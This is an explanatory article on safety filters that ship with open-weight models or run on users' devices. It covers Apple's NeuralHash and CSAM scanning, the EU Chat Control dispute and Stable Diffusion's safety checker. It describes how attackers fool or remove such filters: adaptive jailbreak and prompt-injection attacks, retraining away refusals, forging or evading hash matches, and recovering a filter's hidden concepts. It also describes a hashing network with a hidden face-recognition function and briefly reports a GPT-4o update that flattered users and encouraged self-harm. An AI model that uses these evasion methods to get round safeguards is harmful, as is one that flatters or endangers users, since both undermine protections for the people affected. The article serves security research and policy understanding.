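# Safety filters in the attacker's hands: guardrails that ship with open-weight models and on users' devices

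## Three ways an attacker can hold a safety filter

A safety filter is a program or model that checks what people send to an AI system, or what the system produces, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Chatbots and image generators use these filters, and similar programs check photographs on phones. Developers usually test a filter against attackers who can only send it inputs and see the results. But attackers can get their own copy of many filters, because the maker has published the filter for download, installed it on users' phones, or packaged it with a model that anyone can modify. They can then study how the filter works on their own hardware, and sometimes they can run the model without it.

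In these cases, the download is mostly a file of numbers called weights. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights, which are set during training, determine what that chain computes. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" usually means more than that, and most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data to themselves, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*.

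### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most safety filters are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as "harmful" and "acceptable". The classifier computes a score, say from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks inputs that score above a threshold the operator picks. A guard model, a language model trained or prompted to act as a safety filter, can work the same way, with the probability it gives to the answer "unsafe" as the score.

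A false positive is an acceptable input that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can block more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It misses 50 harmful messages and blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the messages it blocks are harmless. An operator who reads the complaints will want to raise the threshold, but each increase lets more harmful messages through.

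Both error rates are averages over a test set, but an attacker looks for the messages that the filter gets wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a person looking for it may well find it. So researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get past a safeguard. That rate depends heavily on how hard the testers tried.

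### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

A separate filter is only one kind of safeguard. Developers also use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Or they can try to keep the model from learning that knowledge through pretraining data filtering, which means removing documents on a dangerous subject before they first train the model. The reason to act this early, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), is that models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and researchers have found it hard to remove afterwards.

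Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. A model with refusal training receives the request and declines. A model that was not trained on the relevant chemistry might try to answer and get it wrong. These safeguards look much the same to an ordinary user of a chat website, since no dangerous answer appears, but the differences between them matter once the user has the files.

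### Copy only, on-device enforcement, full control

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, sells a firewall for AI applications. According to Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, the firewall uses Llama Guard, a guard model that Meta publishes for download, to screen prompts at the network level before they reach a customer's model. In this copy-only situation, an attacker can test wordings at length on their own copy of the filter but cannot switch off the one running on Cloudflare's machines. The attacker's copy may also differ from Cloudflare's, since an operator can choose its own threshold or put other checks around the filter.

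In on-device enforcement, the filter runs and makes its decision on hardware that the user holds, while the vendor controls the software around it. Apple's Communication Safety, for example, checks photos and videos on a child's device, such as an iPhone, for nudity, gore and violence. Apple receives neither the pictures nor any notice that the software found something. If the parents have set a Screen Time passcode, a child under 13 needs a parent to enter it before a flagged picture opens. The protection depends on the vendor's software as much as on the classifier, because a user who breaks the vendor's control of the operating system can stop the filter from running.

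A user who downloads an open-weight chatbot with its bundled filter and runs both on a desktop computer has full control. No operator stands between this user and the model, so the user decides whether the filter runs and can also change the model's weights.

In the first two situations, every request has to pass through the filter, so the main question is whether someone can fool it. Under full control, even a filter that nobody has ever fooled gives no protection if the user doesn't run it, so the main question becomes whether the user can remove the safeguard and still have a useful model. Many disputes about "robust" open-model safeguards confuse these two questions. A low attack success rate shows that a safeguard is hard to fool, but not whether it is hard to remove.

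### What gradients give an attacker

A copy of a filter gives white-box access: knowledge of a model's parameters, so that its holder can compute the model's internal calculations and gradients. The gradient of a filter's score is a list with one entry for each number in the input. Each entry states how fast the score would rise or fall if that number went up slightly. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on a side, consists of 150,528 such numbers. Write $s(x)$ for the score of image $x$, $g_i$ for the entries of the gradient and $\delta_i$ for small changes to the image. Then

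$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Images are fragile because the effects of many small changes add up. Changes too small to see can shift the score a long way if 150,000 of them all push it in the same direction, and the gradient gives that direction. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if it is within a small distance of an ordinary one but the classifier gets it wrong.

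An attacker who has the filter's weights can compute how a small change to each part of the input would affect the score in a single backward pass through the network. An outsider who sees only scores has to change the input, query the filter and compare the results, learning a little each time. An outsider who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" learns even less, because most small changes don't alter the verdict. Outsiders' queries also go through the operator's machines, so the operator can count them and close the account.

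The advantage is smaller for text, or at least less dependable. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no word lies a tenth of the way from "dog" to "cat", so a gradient computed on text points towards values that match no word. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judge gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. They add that expert humans routinely do better than the automated tools. Yet in one of their own tests, a gradient method succeeded 96% of the time against a defence that adds a protective instruction to the prompt. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) read the literature as showing that white-box attacks are highly effective and can beat the best attacks made without access to a model's internals. Both readings can be right if the methods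 work well in some settings and poorly in others. Even where gradients fail, an attacker with a private copy of the filter can see its scores instead of only its verdicts, and can practise unobserved for as long as time and computing power allow.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two reasons why keeping a filter secret does little to protect it. First, someone with a device that runs the model can recover it from the device's software. This applies directly to cases such as NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching program. Second, different models tend to make overlapping mistakes, so an input that fools a substitute model often fools the hidden original too.

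### What would the key be?

Cryptographers settled a version of this problem long ago. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The modern form, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Armies lose machines and codebooks, but a key is short and its owners can change it in minutes.

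Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and set two conditions for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. Few parts of a learned filter meet both conditions. The weights fail the first because replacing them requires retraining, and a published filter's weights are already public. The threshold is easy to change, but an attacker can narrow down its value by comparing the operator's verdicts with scores from a private copy, and changing it also shifts the operator's error rates.

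Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions, and Carlini and colleagues give them as an example of a legitimate secret, but they may not be enough to stop an attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that attackers can handle randomised defences by targeting their average behaviour, which requires knowing only how the defender draws the numbers.

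The analogy with encryption no longer holds when the attacker has full control. A cipher scrambles the message, so an enemy without the key cannot read it. But a model works perfectly well without an ordinary filter, so even an ideal secret inside the filter would not stop the attacker from running the model alone.

### Adaptive attacks

If secrecy cannot carry the weight, a defence has to hold against people who know how it works, and its designers have to test it that way. An adaptive attack is a test attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The need for it shows in the usual definition of robustness. For a classifier $f$, inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, and a loss $L$ that grows as the classifier goes wrong, Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss as

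$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ lies from the original and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Without the "max" this is an ordinary average error. With it, the tester must find the worst permitted version of every input, which is usually beyond computation. Testers therefore substitute the worst version that their attack happens to find. A weak attack finds little, and the defence looks strong.

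This happened repeatedly in research on image classifiers in the late 2010s. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that were claimed to withstand white-box attack, all from papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient wrong, random, or unusably large or small. Standard attacks then failed, even though inputs that fooled the classifier still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. The better of the other two defences used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. On a standard set of small photographs, it classified 47% of attacked images correctly, while an undefended network gets 95% of ordinary images right.

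In response to the criticism, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests by 2020, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The tests helped less than one would expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they took from the main conferences, using only known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

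Those earlier results concerned images and mostly small classifiers, but the same pattern has appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to draw forbidden output from a model, and prompt injections, in which text that the model reads contains hostile instructions. The reported attack success rates for most of the twelve were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The tests allowed the attacker generous computing power and were meant to establish whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. A 95% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a casual user would get through, but operators could learn almost nothing from the earlier near-zero figures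 about how a defence would fare against a determined attacker.

Attackers also need only one way through, while the defender has to rule out all of them, and no testing protocol removes that advantage. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no defence against the older problem of adversarial examples yet satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness across the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

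### Safeguards that a user cannot trivially disable

Adaptive attacks measure whether someone can fool a safeguard, while Casper and colleagues consider whether someone can remove it. They count a technical safeguard as having distinct implications for open-weight models only if it applies to open releases and users "cannot trivially" disable it. Under this test, they explicitly exclude filters for harmful outputs, ordinary refusal training and content moderation tools. The remaining safeguards mostly involve work on the model itself, such as curating its training data or training it to resist tampering (changes to its weights or internal activity that remove a safeguard).

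The distinction between external filters and built-in safeguards is useful, but it depends heavily on the word "trivially". Switching off an external filter takes almost no effort. Undoing refusals takes some further training, and thousands of open-weight text models retrained to remove them are already in circulation. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make the job harder. External filters and built-in safeguards therefore differ in how much effort an attacker needs to remove them, and a developer who claims tamper resistance should quantify that effort.

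Bundled filters are still useful, and Casper and colleagues call such tools very valuable to release alongside open models. A school that sets up a homework helper, for example, wants the filter and will leave it on. Many other users, as Bengio and colleagues observe, lack the skill or motive to remove it. But the filter does not hinder highly motivated misusers.

Mistakes in an open release also persist. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than three million times a month. Zingg and colleagues add that people install software patches to protect themselves, but someone who uses a model to harm others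 gains nothing from a safer version and will keep the old one.

### What openness gives in return

The case for publishing is nonetheless strong. Outsiders can test an open model and find flaws that its developer missed, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, broke thirteen defences whose designers had all released their source code or supplied it on request. If the designers had kept the code private, their claims of robustness might have stood for years. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed language models also began with work on open ones.

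Running a model locally keeps sensitive material on the user's own hardware. A clinic can process patient notes without sending them to another company's servers, and a phone can check a child's photographs without anyone at Apple seeing them. Access to an open model is also hard to revoke. Zingg and colleagues cite the export controls that the US government temporarily placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as a reminder that access to a closed model can end suddenly.

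They nevertheless conclude that openness currently favours the attacker for jailbreaks and prompt injections, mainly because developers have no cheap and reliable way to repair a language model and cannot make users adopt the repair. This argument is strongest under full control. It is considerably weaker for a published filter running on an operator's own servers, because the operator can replace it with a better version overnight for all users, whether or not they want the change.

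## Apple's NeuralHash and scanning on the user's own device

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones and iPads would check photographs against a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage service. Other companies ran such checks on their own servers, where they could see every picture. Apple planned to run the check on the device, so that it would learn nothing about ordinary photographs. Everyone with an iPhone, including the people Apple hoped to catch, would therefore have a copy of the matching program, NeuralHash.

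Apple presented the plan with two other changes, including a nudity warning for children's phones. According to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021), the three changes affected different people and products.

### From a photograph to 96 bits

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that similar images get the same or nearly the same code. A cryptographic hash, which programmers use to check that a file is intact, changes completely when one pixel changes, so it cannot be used to recognise a picture that someone has resized.

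NeuralHash computes a picture's code in two steps, which *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes from files found on a Mac. First, a small neural network with 1.8 million weights turns the picture, resized to 360 by 360 pixels, into 128 numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space. Training on pairs of pictures moves the points for a photograph and its cropped or rescaled copy closer together, and the points for different photographs further apart.

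In the second step, 96 fixed planes cut through the space, and each bit of the code records on which side of one plane the point lies. Write $M(x)$ for the point that belongs to picture $x$ and $b_i$ for the direction of plane $i$. Then

$$h_i(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b_i\cdot M(x)>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad i=1,\dots,96.$$

Two points that lie close together are on the same side of most planes, so their codes mostly agree. But with 96 planes, a point often lies very near one of them, and a tiny change to the picture can then flip a bit.

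Accounts differ on how many bits of a picture's hash could change before Apple's system would no longer match it. Caudill (2021) says in a blog post that NeuralHash gives an altered copy the same hash, which makes matching simple. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too. If only exact matches count, changing one bit of the hash is enough to hide a picture.

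### Matches that the phone's owner cannot see

Apple (2021) described the rest of the design in a security review, published on 13 August according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally hold abuse images in the United States, so Apple had to get the codes from outside the company. It would use only codes submitted independently by at least two child-safety organisations working under different governments. Apple would then blind the list by scrambling the codes with a secret key, and ship it inside the operating system, so someone who extracted the list from a phone could not read the codes.

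For each photo being uploaded to iCloud, the phone computes the code and uses it, with the blinded list, to encrypt a safety voucher, a small package containing a low-resolution copy of the photo. The phone follows the same steps whether or not the photo matches, so even an owner who watches every step cannot tell whether it matched. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) presents this as a new variant of private set intersection, a way for two parties to find which entries their lists share without revealing the rest to each other.

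Apple's servers cannot read the matches until an account has enough of them. One key per account encrypts the contents of the vouchers, and each matching voucher gives the server one share of that key. With a threshold of 30, the server needs 30 shares to reconstruct the key, because the shares are points on a curve that takes 30 points to determine, just as a straight line takes two. The phone also mixes in dummy vouchers containing only noise, so that Apple cannot count the matches of an account below the threshold.

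Once an account passes the threshold, the server opens the matching vouchers and compares the small pictures in them with the list again, using a second, independent perceptual hash. Apple's reviewers then look at the pictures that still match. If they see abuse material, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

### Why thirty matches?

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not abuse material and found three false matches. For its calculations it assumed a worse rate, one in a million. (Apple describes this margin as two orders of magnitude, though the two figures differ by a factor of 33.)

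Suppose an account holds 100,000 innocent photographs. At a rate of one false match per million photographs, the expected number of false matches is $\lambda = 0.1$. If false matches occur independently, the chance of at least $k$ of them is roughly $\lambda^k/k!$, which falls very quickly as $k$ grows.

| Matches needed before Apple can look | Chance that this innocent account qualifies |
|---|---|
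| 1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 | about 1 in 210 |
| 3 | about 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | about 1 in 4 trillion |

Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any one account to be below one in a trillion. A threshold of eight matches would have achieved that here, but Apple expected to start at 30 because it based its calculation on a library larger than any it actually stored. At that threshold, the chance stays below one in 30 trillion even for an account with five million photographs.

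The calculation assumes that false matches are independent and equally likely for every photograph, but they are more likely for faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran it on 202,599 unaltered celebrity portraits. They found 12 cases of visibly different pictures with the same code, the first after about 70,000 pictures. With an ideal 96-bit code, the first would be expected after around $2^{48}$ pictures, or 280 trillion. A set of photographs without people produced no such cases. Because portraits resemble one another in ways that push many bits towards the same value, the 96 bits distinguish them about as well as 31 independent bits would.

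Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a million such portraits, 0.06% would share a code with a different picture. If Apple's list contained the codes of a million similar portraits, a library of 50,000 more would produce about 30 false matches by chance. This case is extreme, because hardly anyone owns 50,000 frontal portraits. Apple's own rate, three false matches in 100 million photographs, is more direct evidence for ordinary libraries because Apple measured it against the real NCMEC codes. But that average is a poor guide to the rate for an account with unusual contents. Apple told the two researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

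The calculation also leaves out false matches that someone makes on purpose.

### After the extraction

Apple had already included the NeuralHash network in released software. Within two weeks of the announcement, developers had extracted it and published pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple said it had expected people to get access to the model. Struppek and colleagues count three programs from that year for making such pairs. Anish Athalye, who had led the study of obfuscated gradients, wrote one of them.

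Struppek and colleagues then measured how often such attacks work. They rebuilt NeuralHash from the extracted weights and compared their copy with a separately extracted version on 100,000 images. Across all the images, the two versions' hashes differed by a single bit. Because the researchers could not use real abuse material, they used a list of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the database.

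Researchers with access to the network's gradients slightly altered 10,000 unrelated pictures and gave 90.8% of them the code of a picture on the list. The changes were hard to see in most of the pictures. The attack aimed for whichever listed code was closest to the original picture's code, so the figure applies to an attacker who can read the list and wants to trigger any match at all.

Avoiding a match was even easier. Three versions of the attack changed the image's code in 98.2% to 100% of cases, usually without a visible difference. These tests counted one flipped bit as an escape, which would not be enough if Apple accepted near matches. But when Struppek and colleagues required up to half of the bits to flip, the least restricted version still succeeded every time, with only slightly more visible changes.

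Some attacks needed no access to the neural network. In tests on about 1.3 million images, several edits available in any photo program changed between a fifth and a third of the hash's bits, and some changed more. Moderate compression, which messaging apps apply automatically, changed only about 2%.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested five older perceptual hashing algorithms, but not NeuralHash. Three were simple public algorithms, the fourth was a variant of one of them, and the fifth was PDQ, which Facebook released for finding prohibited images. The simulated attacker could see the hash of any picture but knew nothing about how the algorithm computed it. More than 99.9% of the pictures the attacker altered no longer matched their originals. Keeping an algorithm's internals secret would therefore have done little to stop an attacker who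 could run it and read the hashes.

An operator can try to catch altered pictures by accepting codes that differ more from those on the list, but then more innocent pictures match too. Jain and colleagues estimated the effect for a list of 100,000 pictures and a service where people share 4.5 billion images a day, WhatsApp's volume in 2017. The five hashes would wrongly flag between about one million and 175 million images a day at the strictest settings they tested, and between 660 million and 3.3 billion at the loosest. These error rates are far higher than the one Apple measured for NeuralHash, so the estimates do not apply to NeuralHash.

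### How far Apple's reply rested on secrecy

Apple had prepared for forged matches before anyone published one. In its review of 13 August, Apple explained that the second hash on the server was meant to reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. If enough forged pictures got past this check, a human reviewer would see that they did not show abuse and would not file a report.

Two parts of this defence need no secrecy. Apple planned to publish the threshold, and a reviewer's judgement doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. But the blinded list is weaker than it looks. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, points out that an attacker who has a picture they know is on the list can run NeuralHash on it to get its code. Criminals who trade in this material presumably have such pictures, as do some government agencies, so blinding stops a curious researcher but does much less against those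 two groups.

The second hash depends on secrecy, but Apple could keep this secret better than most. It largely meets Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret, because Apple could replace a program on its own servers without changing anything on users' phones, and an attacker would get almost no feedback from it. A forged picture would also have to match a listed code under two different programs, one of which the attacker has never seen. Struppek and colleagues object that a server-side check requires the provider to be able to read the images, which undermines the promise of privacy. Apple's design partly avoids this, because the server opens only the small copies in matching vouchers, and only once the number of matches exceeds the threshold.

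Forgers could still waste the reviewers' time. But an innocent user would lose an account only if forged pictures got past the threshold, the second hash and a human reviewer. Struppek and colleagues attacked only NeuralHash and tested none of those three safeguards.

Apple's second hash, threshold and reviewers do not help against people who alter real abuse images to escape a match, because they can only discard matches that NeuralHash has already made. The threshold helps someone who hides most of a collection, because Apple cannot see the few pictures that still match. Jain and colleagues modelled this for the older hashes, with offenders whose 1,000 pictures included 100 altered illegal ones. Those offenders were about as likely to reach a given number of matches as people with no illegal pictures.

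### The case for scanning and the case against it

Apple postponed the launch within a month, as *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* noted on 4 September 2021. It had abandoned the plan by December 2022, when the blogger Michael Tsai reported the news in a post he later listed in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). The technical attacks were part of the reason, but critics objected at least as strongly to client-side scanning itself, which checks content on the user's device before the device encrypts or uploads it.

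Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), several of whom invented widely used encryption systems, made the best-known case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets*. They argued that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices, and that once it existed, governments would press to extend it beyond clearly illegal material and users could do little to resist. They also thought it would work badly, because someone with access to the model, or even just its training data, could alter virtually any content to escape detection.

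The worry about expansion has a technical basis, because NeuralHash compares pictures with a list and nothing in the program restricts that list to abuse material. Educated Guesswork notes, for example, that Apple could add a digital artwork to the list and find everyone who had copied it. Apple answered that it would refuse any request to add other material, that two organisations under different governments would have to submit the same picture, and that its reviewers would report only abuse. These safeguards are obstacles for a single government acting in secret, but they are weaker against several governments acting together or a law that Apple has to obey.

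Child-safety organisations point to the scale of the abuse. NCMEC received more than 21 million reports of online child sexual exploitation in 2020, 28% more than the year before. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, prevents companies from checking pictures on their servers. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, holds that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. The privacy claim has some force, because the software only has to check whether a family photograph is a copy of a picture that experts have already confirmed as abuse, not judge what it shows.

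The evasion results do not refute this case, because a filter that is easy to evade can still catch many people who take no precautions, and companies do find large amounts of this material by matching hashes. But the results weaken the argument for scanning everyone's phone, because the people who take precautions are likely to include the most committed offenders, while everyone loses privacy.

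### Can users check what the filter looks for?

Access to the filter has mostly helped attackers so far, but phone owners also have reason to inspect a program that could report them to the police. Apple relied on such inspection, and repeatedly says in its review that security researchers can verify its claims by inspecting the code. It also promised to publish a root hash, a short fingerprint of the whole blinded database, which users could compare with the one on their phone.

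The comparison would show that Apple had not given one user a special list, but not which pictures were on the list, since revealing the codes would help people forge matches or evade detection. Apple proposed that outside auditors confirm that every entry came from the participating organisations, but the public would still have to trust those organisations about the pictures behind the codes.

Even someone with a complete copy of the program may be unable to tell its purpose. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a hashing network to recognise copies of images, as advertised, and also the face of one chosen person. This second function was harder to notice because the network did not recognise faces in general. The function stayed inactive until someone added a single picture to the database, and that picture could look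 like ordinary illegal material. Phones with such a filter could then help to locate the chosen person.

No evidence suggests that Apple hid a face-recognition function in NeuralHash, and Apple states that the system cannot find features such as faces from abuse images. But researchers cannot check this by reading the model's 1.8 million weights as they would read program code. In tests on ordinary pictures, a model with such a function would look like a normal copy detector, and an inspector who didn't know which face to try would be unlikely to discover it. Human review would stop the resulting matches from becoming police reports if the reviewers were honest, but it offers no protection if the company that employs them is misusing the filter.

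Outsiders' access to NeuralHash has still been useful. The program remains on Apple's devices, although Apple has not disclosed what it now does there. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel noticed that a new version had apparently arrived on Macs in early 2024, without an official explanation, and found that its rate of false matches was nearly the same as the old version's. They could establish this because the program was on machines they owned, but they could not determine why Apple keeps it there.

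### Warnings that stay on the phone

The nudity warnings from the 2021 announcement caused far less trouble and still exist as Apple's Communication Safety feature. Google's Messages app similarly uses a classifier on the phone to blur pictures that may contain nudity. These classifiers have a harder task than NeuralHash because they must classify pictures that nobody has seen before, but more mistakes are acceptable because each one does little harm.

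In Apple's original design, a child who received a picture that the classifier flagged saw a warning and could open it anyway. If the child was under 13 and the parents had asked for notifications, the child saw a second warning that opening the picture would alert the parents. No report went to Apple or the police. Someone could send a harmless picture that fooled the classifier, but at worst this would confuse a parent, who could look at the picture on the child's phone and see the mistake.

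A nudity warning such as Apple's Communication Safety does not replace CSAM detection. One reader quoted by Tsai says that Communication Safety protects children from sending and receiving nudity, while the European proposals aim to catch adults who share abuse material. The evasion rates matter much more for CSAM detection, because those adults have a strong reason to defeat the scanner, whereas many users of a nudity warning want it to work.

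### European law in December 2026

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, widely known as "Chat Control", that included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages. Providers cannot scan such messages on their servers, so the proposal would have led to client-side scanning. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the explicit obligation to scan in November 2025.

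Scanning is currently voluntary. In July 2026 the EU renewed the temporary rules that permit it, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The rules apply until 3 April 2028 and exclude end-to-end encrypted communications. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan under them.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. In the central dispute, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the Council wants to let providers choose to scan all their users, while the European Parliament wants to make them scan suspects. A sixth round of political talks in late September brought no agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming,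 in which adults approach children online to abuse them. Parliament would limit searches to known material and specific users, and would require approval in advance.

That extension would require a different technique, because a hash can recognise only pictures that are already on a list. To find new images or grooming, providers need classifiers that judge unfamiliar pictures and conversations. Apple's figure of three false matches in 100 million can't be used to estimate how often those classifiers would be wrong.

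By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law, which would have kept out client-side scanning as well. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow providers to scan on users' devices (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*), though it would not require them to.

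Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety online is at risk unless EU institutions agree without delay. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators plan to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, remain in force until April 2028.

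## The safety checker shipped with Stable Diffusion

On 22 August 2022, a year after Apple announced its scanning plan, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Comparable models, such as OpenAI's DALL·E 2, ran only on their makers' servers. Stable Diffusion had open weights and needed about 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good home computer could run it. The download included a safety checker, a filter that examined each finished picture and replaced any that looked sexual with a black rectangle.

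Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as a default part of the package that removes pictures the user may not want, and says its parameters "can be readily adjusted". A filter can achieve this modest aim on the user's own computer because the user wants it to work. But the model also needed more serious protection. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the training data contained adult material and that nobody should use the model in a product without additional safety mechanisms.

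### Comparing a picture with seventeen phrases

The developers published the filter's code but did not explain it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how the filter makes its decisions.

The filter relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Its training brings the vectors of a picture and a matching caption close together, so the vector for "dog" is closer to those of dog photographs than to those of bridge photographs. This let the developers define the filter with 17 short phrases, which they turned into vectors once and stored, instead of training a classifier on a collection of forbidden pictures.

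To compare two vectors, the filter computes their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Write $u$ for the picture's vector, $c_i$ for the vector of concept $i$ and $t_i$ for that concept's threshold. The filter blanks the picture if, for any of the 17 concepts,

$$s_i=\frac{u\cdot c_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}>t_i .$$

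Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, with $u=(1,2,2)$ for a picture and $c=(6,2,-3)$ for a concept. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives $6+4-6=4$. The vectors have lengths 3 and 7, so the similarity is $4/21$, or about 0.190. This is below a threshold of 0.195, so the filter doesn't flag the picture for this concept and goes on to check the others.

Three more vectors represent children. If a picture is close enough to one of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds slightly. In the example, lowering the threshold by 0.01 to 0.185 would make the filter blank the same picture.

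This design takes little computation, but it is crude. The filter uses one vector to represent the whole picture, so an explicit detail in a crowded scene affects the score less than one that fills the frame, even though a viewer sees it just as clearly. In one test by Rando and colleagues, about half the pictures generated from a sexually explicit request got past the filter. They suggested dividing pictures into parts and checking each part separately.

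### The hidden list

The developers released the 17 vectors without the phrases they represent. They hid the concepts to make reverse-engineering less likely, according to their description of the model, which DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* reproduces. When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers gave another reason, which was to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

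The phrases were easy to recover because CLIP is public, so anyone could compute the vectors of likely words and see which matched. Rando and colleagues identified 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and came close on the other two, using about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent cheaply. Apple had scrambled its list of image codes with a secret key, which prevents this kind of guessing, but the Stable Diffusion vectors had no key.

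All 17 phrases referred to nudity or sex, not violence or gore, so the filter let violent pictures through, including pictures of violence against children. The stricter treatment of pictures showing children did not block these, because it only lowered the thresholds for the sexual concepts.

The safety checker would not catch a picture of a murder, though a developer building a drawing app for schools in September 2022 might reasonably have assumed from its name that it would. If the checker's developers had published its list of concepts, anyone could have seen the gap and added a second filter. When someone asked about the hidden concepts on a public page for reporting software problems, the developers did not point to the list, although LAION, the organisation behind the training data, had put a version of it online in a repository that nothing linked to. That version didn't explain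 how the filter used the phrases, and it gave five special concepts where the filter had three.

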